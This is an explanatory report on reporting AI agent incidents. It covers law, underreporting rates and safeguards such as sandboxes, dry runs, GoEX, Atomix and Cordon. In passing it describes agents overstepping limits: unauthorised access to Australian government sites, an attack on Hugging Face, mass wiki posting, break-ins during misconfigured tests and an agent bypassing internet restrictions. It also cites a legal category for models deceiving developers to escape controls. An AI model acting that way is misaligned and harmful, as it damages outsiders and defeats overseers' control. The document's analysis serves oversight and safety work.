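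OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, lets any OpenAI employee flag a case in which a model behaves in ways its developer didn't intend. Safety teams then decide whether to publish it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish simple cases within 6 business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12.

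OpenAI has set no timetable for complex cases, including those that may require notifying a third party. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face would have been one of them. The cases most likely to have hurt an outsider therefore have no publication deadline.

After the late email to Services Australia, Jason Kwon told Australia's parliament that OpenAI now reports data security incidents immediately. According to White in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, Kwon said staff had treated the breach as a technical problem and looked for technical contacts. He thought in hindsight that they should have gone directly to government officials.

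### What does the law require in December 2026?

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring the whole chain, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed and puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer is a business that uses the system. A company that builds an agent for its own use can be both.

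Under Article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system must monitor how it works. If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities. Article 72 requires the provider to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on the system's performance, including data from deployers, for as long as the system is in use. This resembles the outcome telemetry that agents mostly lack.

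The provider must then report serious incidents to the national authority where they happened. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires the report as soon as the provider has established a probable link to its system, and no more than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first, so uncertainty doesn't justify failing to report. The provider must not change the system in a way that could interfere with the investigation before it has told the authorities.

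Few agents will fall under these rules. The high-risk areas in Mondaq's *EU AI Act* include recruitment, education, border control and access to essential services. An agent that refunds parcels isn't in a listed area. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system cannot be high-risk unless its provider intends it for a listed use, although the Commission would assess linked agents as a whole.

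The incident must also be serious, meaning that it involves a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A recruitment agent that illegally rejected older applicants could meet this test, but a 120-euro refund could not.

According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027, and those for safety components of regulated products to 2 August 2028. Systems already in service on those dates will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, though it is somewhat uncertain how this applies to public authorities.

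A separate set of rules applies to the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act, sets reporting deadlines that act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists by type of harm:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
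- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

The developer must update its report every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

The code applies to models themselves, so it can cover an agent in any industry, but its categories leave gaps. OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the incident fits none of the categories cleanly.

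Commentators disagree about whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers it reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that OpenAI had to report it, though Hennis writes for a training company and Herbosch for a specialist legal publication. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

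The two American state laws deal with catastrophes. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and requires them to report "critical safety incidents". These are:

- tampering with or theft of a model's parameters that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack by a model that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
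- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these does not require actual harm. California must also give the public a way to report, which is the kind of channel outsiders need, but it covers only the same narrow set of incidents. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's definitions but sets a shorter deadline.

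| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Time limit | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | National authority | 15 days; shorter for the worst cases | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models that signed it | EU AI Office and national authorities | 2 to 15 days | Since August 2025 |
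| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A new state office | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

None of these rules would cover the wrong refund, though older laws do cover some ordinary mistakes. If an agent emails a customer's records to a stranger, the EU's data protection law generally requires the operator to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Banks must report major computer incidents under a separate EU law. According to A&O Shearman, the Commission's draft guidance would require them to file an additional AI Act report only when an incident affects fundamental rights.

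Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, similarly said in remarks reported by White that AI companies asking for more regulation may not know how far existing law already applies to them. But under these laws, the information goes to regulators and sometimes to the people affected, so the model's developer may not receive it. The operator's report may also describe a leak without mentioning that an agent caused it.

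### What Australia has proposed

On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that AI companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. According to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic had both told parliament that they would welcome such a law, since at the time they decided for themselves whether to notify. A new regulator would be able to test models and fine companies. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

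"Misaligned behaviour" could cover much smaller harms than the American laws do, depending on how the bill defines it. The plan is less settled than the announcement made it sound. The review behind it recommended that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays the Guardian's reporting. The government hasn't set the time limit for telling affected parties. It expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, and will clarify how its own agencies should pass on the reports they receive.

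Other governments are considering similar steps. A week after Albanese's announcement, advisers to California's governor recommended wider incident reporting (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). On the same day in Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting as one of ten gaps in the country's safeguards.

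### How many reports never arrive?

Medicine has decades of experience with this kind of reporting. Doctors can report a patient's bad reaction to a drug to a national system, and in some countries they must. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for reactions, for instance by going through patients' records, and then checked how many had been reported. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 82% and 98%. In the studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

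*Determinants of Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (López-González et al., 2009) reviewed 45 studies of why health professionals don't report these reactions. The belief that only severe reactions need reporting was a reason in 95% of the studies, and lack of time or interest was a reason in 77%. An employee at the marketplace who has just repaid a seller's 120 euros could easily think the incident was too minor to report.

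The range of reporting rates makes it hard to estimate how many cases go unreported. If a developer received 30 reports of wrong refunds and assumed that 6% of cases are reported, it would estimate 500 cases in all. The estimate would be about 170 at a reporting rate of 18% and 1,500 at 2%, the two ends of the middle half of rates. A difference in the number of reports from two operators might also mean only that one of them reports more conscientiously.

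Problems with agents could be reported less often than problems with drugs, because a doctor usually knows which drug the patient took, while the seller may not know that an agent was involved. They could also be reported more often, because an operator's software could file a report automatically whenever a refund fails, and doctors have nothing quite like that. The medical studies also measure reports to an official system, while an operator would be writing to a supplier. The 94% figure therefore can't be used as a forecast for agents, but it is a good reason not to assume that no harm occurred because none was reported.

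Reports are still useful for discovering that a type of fault exists. If five sellers complain in one week that an agent refunded the wrong order, the developer has something to investigate, even if it can't tell whether there were 10 such cases or 500. To estimate the rate, it would need something like the random audits that an operator can run on its own records. OpenAI similarly warns that its published cases are not evidence of how often models misbehave.

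### Would operators agree to report?

An operator's transcripts contain other people's information, such as a customer's address or complaint, and the operator may have promised to keep it confidential. In 2024, Chan and colleagues argued that if agents do much of what people now do themselves, information about the agents may amount to information about their users. They suggest varying the level of detail. Most recipients would get totals, some would get records without names, and identifiable records would require a compelling reason and perhaps a third party's approval.

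Totals can be made safer with differential privacy, a method that adds random noise so that the published figure reveals very little about any one person. Suppose 37 of the marketplace's 10,000 refunds in a month were wrong, and each customer accounts for at most one of them. In a common version of the method, the marketplace would report

37 + noise, where P(|noise| > *t*) = e^(−*εt*).

The number *ε* sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller *ε* means more noise. With *ε* = 0.5, the reported figure is within about 6 of the true number 95% of the time, so the developer would usually see a figure between 31 and 43. If a new model version raised the true number to 80, the developer would notice the increase.

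Noise in aggregate reports hides small counts, so it would hide a single serious case. Anthropic's study of its API traffic had the same problem because it excluded groups with too few customers. The developer also can't trace a total back to a particular run. Aggregate reports are therefore good for tracking common faults, but for a serious incident, someone still has to hand over an individual record.

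Operators may also hold back reports to protect trade secrets. A shop may not want rivals to learn how often its agent makes mistakes, and some developers compete with their own customers. An intermediary could partly solve this, as one does in aviation. In the United States, pilots can send safety reports to NASA, which isn't their regulator. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty. The EU and California also keep reports to their authorities out of public view, which protects secrets but means that other operators using the same model may not hear of a fault.

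Liability may be the hardest objection to answer, because knowing about a harm can create duties that an ignorant company doesn't have. An operator that measures its failures also creates records that claimants could use against it. The EU deadlines run from the day a company becomes aware of an incident. If the code's five-day limit for cyber breaches had applied to the Medicare case, the five days would have started when OpenAI's staff found the breach in August. The weeks before anyone read the transcripts would not have counted, so a company gains time by reading its records slowly.

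Lawmakers can reduce this incentive. American health privacy rules treat a data breach as discovered on the day the organisation would have known of it with reasonable diligence. The AI Act's duty to collect performance data has a similar purpose, since a provider that collects nothing violates it. Australia's planned protection for prompt reports would make it less risky for organisations to admit what they know. Operators would still face claimants' lawyers under all of these rules, and some will probably still prefer not to measure.

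Operators and developers don't have to wait for legislation. They could agree in their contract that the operator will report outcomes, perhaps in exchange for help with diagnosing faults. For each confirmed failure, a short report could contain:

- the developer's request identifier and the affected system's own identifier, such as a refund number
- the intended effect, the actual status and the date of the check
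- whether the action affected anyone outside the operator's business
- how the operator found out.

Operators could report this without naming customers. The last item would let the developer see how many failures only audits found, and so how many it would miss if it relied on complaints. The operator would also have to report how many actions its agents took so that the developer could calculate a failure rate.

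The seller isn't a party to that contract. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their agreements require notice of incidents that start in a vendor's systems and reach theirs, including when they have no direct relationship with the vendor. A marketplace could give its sellers similar notice by marking each refund an agent ordered and naming a contact who can look up the run.

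## How much of the gap can sandboxes, dry runs and delayed execution close?

Reports reach a developer after an action has affected someone, but an operator can also try to find out beforehand what an action will do. A sandbox is a closed environment where the agent's actions reach only systems that the sandbox's owner controls and can inspect. In a dry run, the real system receives a request and reports what it would change, without making the change. Delayed execution holds a real action until a person or a program has checked it.

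Sandboxes, dry runs and delayed execution can each catch a bad refund before the money moves. But none of them collects data on what happens after a real refund goes out, so they can reduce bad outcomes without measuring the ones that remain.

### Snapshots and comparisons

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state, such as the rows in a database or the files in a folder. A tester takes one before the agent starts and another after it stops, and a program lists the differences. Unlike end-state grading, this doesn't require a correct answer prepared in advance. On a live system, the list would also include changes that customers and staff made in the meantime.

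Runs must also be isolated from each other, because a refund left over from one attempt could look like an effect of the next. Thinkingbox, from Li and colleagues, opens a separate tool session for each attempt.

A comparison covers only what the snapshot recorded. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of restoring a folder after an agent had damaged it. The ordinary restore command in Git, a version-control program, left a median of 73 differences because it ignored files Git had not been told to track, and work could not resume in any of the 15 trials. After a more thorough cleanup, work could resume in 12 trials, but not in the other three because Git had not restored the files' permissions. The researchers' own software, also called Cordon, left no differences, and work could resume in all 15 trials.

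Cordon can also miss changes. Copying files takes time, so its snapshots skip some folders whose contents change constantly, and changes there won't appear in the comparison.

### How closely do simulated outcomes match real ones?

Testers can't copy a bank, so they need a substitute. In 2023, Ruan, Dong and colleagues released ToolEmu, which uses a language model to simulate tools. If the agent calls a banking tool, the model generates a plausible reply. The researchers tested agents on 36 tools without building any of them, and used another model to look for risky behaviour. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified would be valid failures in the real world.

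The 68.8% figure is three years old, and a current model might imitate a bank better. It also covers only false alarms. If an emulated bank always replies at once, an agent that handles timeouts badly will pass, and the figure does not count that missed failure. The reviewers also judged only whether a failure was realistic, which is weaker evidence than seeing the same failure happen with the real tool.

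Thinkingbox runs its tools as ordinary code, so the same refund request changes the database the same way every time. That makes the tests repeatable, but the code may still behave differently from the real service. If the sandbox's payment tool never sends a refund back after nine days, agents tested in it won't have to handle that case.

People are harder to simulate than payment companies. Li and colleagues' simulated users keep the same goal throughout, but a real customer might change her mind halfway, or give up and dispute the charge with her bank.

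An operator could measure how closely a sandbox matches real outcomes by rerunning past jobs in it. Suppose a shop reruns 200 past refunds, of which 190 arrived and ten failed. If all 200 succeed in the sandbox, it agrees with reality 95% of the time but misses every failure. The shop should therefore measure agreement separately for the refunds that failed.

### Is the sandbox closed?

Comparing snapshots can't detect effects outside the sandbox. In Anthropic's misconfigured tests, it would have missed the break-ins even if the snapshots had covered the whole simulated network, because the affected machines belonged to other companies.

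Closing the boundary completely makes some tests less realistic. For example, an agent that looks up public statistics needs web pages. The tester can give it saved copies, which don't react to what the agent does, or access to the live web, where the agent can affect strangers, as one did in the Medicare case.

After the incidents, OpenAI added network restrictions and monitoring, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). OpenAI also held back a version of its Astra model that had failed safety evaluations, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*. Anthropic introduced its live monitors.

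Monitoring is needed because restrictions can fail. According to an NDTV Profit headline, OpenAI paused training and tool use for its top models after an agent bypassed "internet curbs".

A simple check before each test might have exposed Anthropic's open connection. The tester sets up a harmless server outside the sandbox and tries to contact it from inside. If the message arrives, the sandbox is open. A failed attempt rules out only the routes the tester tried, and an agent may find others.

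### Dry runs and undo

Some cloud services already offer dry runs, which let a programmer test whether a request would succeed. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that services could also show a preview of the changed state for the user to approve. For the refund, the preview might list the order number, the last digits of the card and the 120 euros. A user who reads it could notice that the order is wrong.

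A preview is a prediction based on the system's state when it is made. If a colleague refunds the same order a minute later, the preview is out of date.

GoEX, the software that Patil and colleagues built, mostly lets the agent act first and has the user check the result afterwards. Patil and colleagues think this is often easier than reviewing a proposed action. They compare it to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, but accept that for an audit report it may be better to check the process. Checking afterwards is reasonable only if the user can reverse a bad result or the possible damage is small.

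For databases, GoEX offers two kinds of undo. It can leave the change provisional until the user confirms it, using a feature most databases already have. This is reliable, but other users may have to wait. Or it can make the change at once and have a language model write a second command to reverse it. GoEX tests the pair of commands on a small database in an isolated container. The model also generates that database, so it may make the same mistake there as in the undo command.

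When an action can't be undone, GoEX limits what the agent can access. A request to send a Slack message gives the agent the user's Slack credentials but not her bank credentials. Patil and colleagues write that a user may tolerate a pizza delivered to the wrong address but still want the agent kept away from her bank account. They describe a design but report no measurements of how well it works.

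Definitions of a reversible action differ on whether someone other than the agent may have to reverse it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls an action reversible only if the agent's software can restore the earlier state without outside help. By that standard, a hotel booking with free cancellation is irreversible, since the hotel has to process the cancellation. Atomix, a more recent system, treats such a booking as reversible. This looser definition would hold back fewer actions, but it relies on the hotel to process the cancellation.

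### Atomix and Cordon

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, divide an agent's actions into three main groups:

- actions that it can cancel later, such as refundable bookings and database writes, which take effect at once
- changes that it can store up, such as some local file edits, which wait until the job is complete
- actions that nobody can take back, such as emails and money transfers, which also wait.

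Suppose an agent tries to book a hotel, a car and a flight, and then writes a confirmation email. The hotel and car bookings go through immediately, but the flight booking fails. Atomix cancels the hotel and the car and discards the unsent email.

While the email waits, the agent gets the reply "queued", which is more accurate than "sent". But someone who reads only that reply can't tell whether the email was later released or discarded, so the operator also needs to keep a record of Atomix's final decision on the job.

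Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should not have gone out, for instance because an earlier step had failed or timed out.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---:|
| No protection | 500 |
| Cancel earlier actions afterwards | 400 |
| Restore a saved state and try again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly marked as reversible | 300 |

Atomix also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older methods did equally well but needed about 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. In the last row, a single wrong label removed most of the protection, and a programmer has to choose that label.

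Holding an action does not show whether it is right. In another test, the agents attempted 22 invalid actions. Atomix released all 22, but released none when a check written for the task was added.

Cordon waits until the whole task is done and then checks its steps together. Until then, it makes local changes on a shadow copy, which the agent sees as the real folder, and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. It also records which results each change or message came from. In Chen and colleagues' example, an agent investigating a fault reads a log that contains a secret access key, summarises the log, and drafts a Slack message from the summary. Each step is reasonable by itself, but the message may reveal something derived from the key.

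Chen and colleagues built 45 risky tasks, and an unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all of them. Checks modelled on nine existing kinds of defence stopped 14 of the actions, detected five too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45, but Chen and colleagues wrote both Cordon and the tasks, so tasks written by someone else would be a harder test. On ordinary tasks from two existing benchmarks, agents succeeded about as often with Cordon as without it, which is some evidence that it doesn't block too much.

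| | GoEX | Atomix | Cordon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect at once | Most actions | Bookings and database writes that it can cancel | Reading data |
| Waits | Database changes, if the user chooses this | Some file edits, emails, transfers | Local changes and outgoing messages |
| Can reverse | Files, databases, and actions with a working undo | Actions that the provider lets it cancel | Local changes on the shadow copy |
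| Measured cost | None reported | 7.7 microseconds per step | 7.5% less to 22.7% more time per task |

Atomix's delay is far too short to notice, since a typical tool takes at least 50 milliseconds to reply. The delay doesn't include the time anyone spends checking.

Cordon's figures include time spent on approvals. The average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds when the tester approved every request. It took 23.6 seconds when the tester rejected risky requests, because the agent stopped earlier. Excluding the wait for approval, tasks under Cordon were about a quarter shorter than tasks without it, so each approval must have taken roughly 12 seconds. A reviewer who was away when the request arrived would add much more. In practice, the main drawback of delayed execution is likely to be the time reviewers take.

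Atomix and Cordon can control only the actions that pass through them. If an agent has another way to send email, such as a script with its own connection, Atomix won't hold the message. If a tool can't provide a description of its effects, Cordon either rejects the tool or records that it crossed Cordon's boundary.

Even with full control, Atomix can't guarantee that several irreversible actions will either all succeed or all fail. If one email goes out and a second keeps failing, it can only report which one went out.

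### A price list, an email and a purchase

In an invented example, coffee prices have risen, and an importer asks its agent to raise the prices of 40 blends by 5% and email the new prices to retailers. The importer also asks it to buy a batch of beans that a broker is offering for the next 30 seconds at 300 euros below the market price.

The agent changes the prices on a copy of the database. A comparison lists 412 changed rows instead of 40, because the agent's search also matched products that only mention a blend in their description. An employee discards the copy, and no customer sees the wrong prices.

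The agent tries again and changes the right 40 rows. Before the new prices go live, the software should check whether anyone has since edited the original rows, or it could overwrite a colleague's work. Atomix does this by comparing version numbers. When Mohammadi and colleagues had four agents compete for the same records, there were almost five conflicts per run without the version check and none with it.

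The importer holds the email for ten minutes. Suppose 2% of such mailings contain an error, each error costs 400 euros because the importer honours the wrong price, and an employee notices 60% of errors during the hold. On average the hold saves

0.02 × 0.6 × 400 = 4.80 euros per mailing.

A ten-minute delay does the importer almost no harm, so the hold is worth having. But 8 in every 1,000 mailings will still go out with an error.

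The agent can't delay the purchase, because the offer would expire first. Suppose 2% of such purchases are mistakes that cost 3,000 euros each. The agent should still buy, because not buying would avoid an expected loss of 60 euros but lose the importer a saving of nearly 300.

A program can still check the purchase in a fraction of a second by comparing the price and quantity with limits the importer set in advance, much as GoEX limits which accounts an agent can reach. If the agent has bought the wrong beans, reselling them doesn't undo the purchase, because the price may have fallen.

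The importer could use the same reasoning for other actions, but it needs figures such as the 2%. It can learn these only by following up on mailings it has already sent and purchases it has already made.

### What the records cover after release

Cordon's outbox shows whether a message is pending, released, aborted or manually recovered. If the software crashes halfway through a command, Cordon flags the command for manual review because it can't determine how far the command got.

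Atomix also tracks failed cancellations. In a test with frequent failures, 43 of 600 jobs left something behind, such as a booking that Atomix could not cancel, and Atomix labelled all 600 jobs correctly. In a similar test with the labelling switched off, it reported 36 such jobs as clean. The labels give operators a list of jobs to follow up, which is the closest either system comes to outcome telemetry.

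The list doesn't include other people's reactions, and as Trofimov and Novikov describe the two systems, neither is designed to cover them. "Released" means that the importer's email has been sent. If a retailer reads it and switches to another supplier, the outbox won't show the switch.

Holding actions can also make an operator's outcome data harder to interpret. Suppose a check blocks 50 of the importer's next 1,000 emails. The error rate among the other 950 may fall even though the agent is making as many mistakes as before. The importer also doesn't learn how many of the 50 were fine, because a blocked email has no outcome. To find out, it could ask an employee to read all 50, or release a random few of those that look harmless and see what happens.
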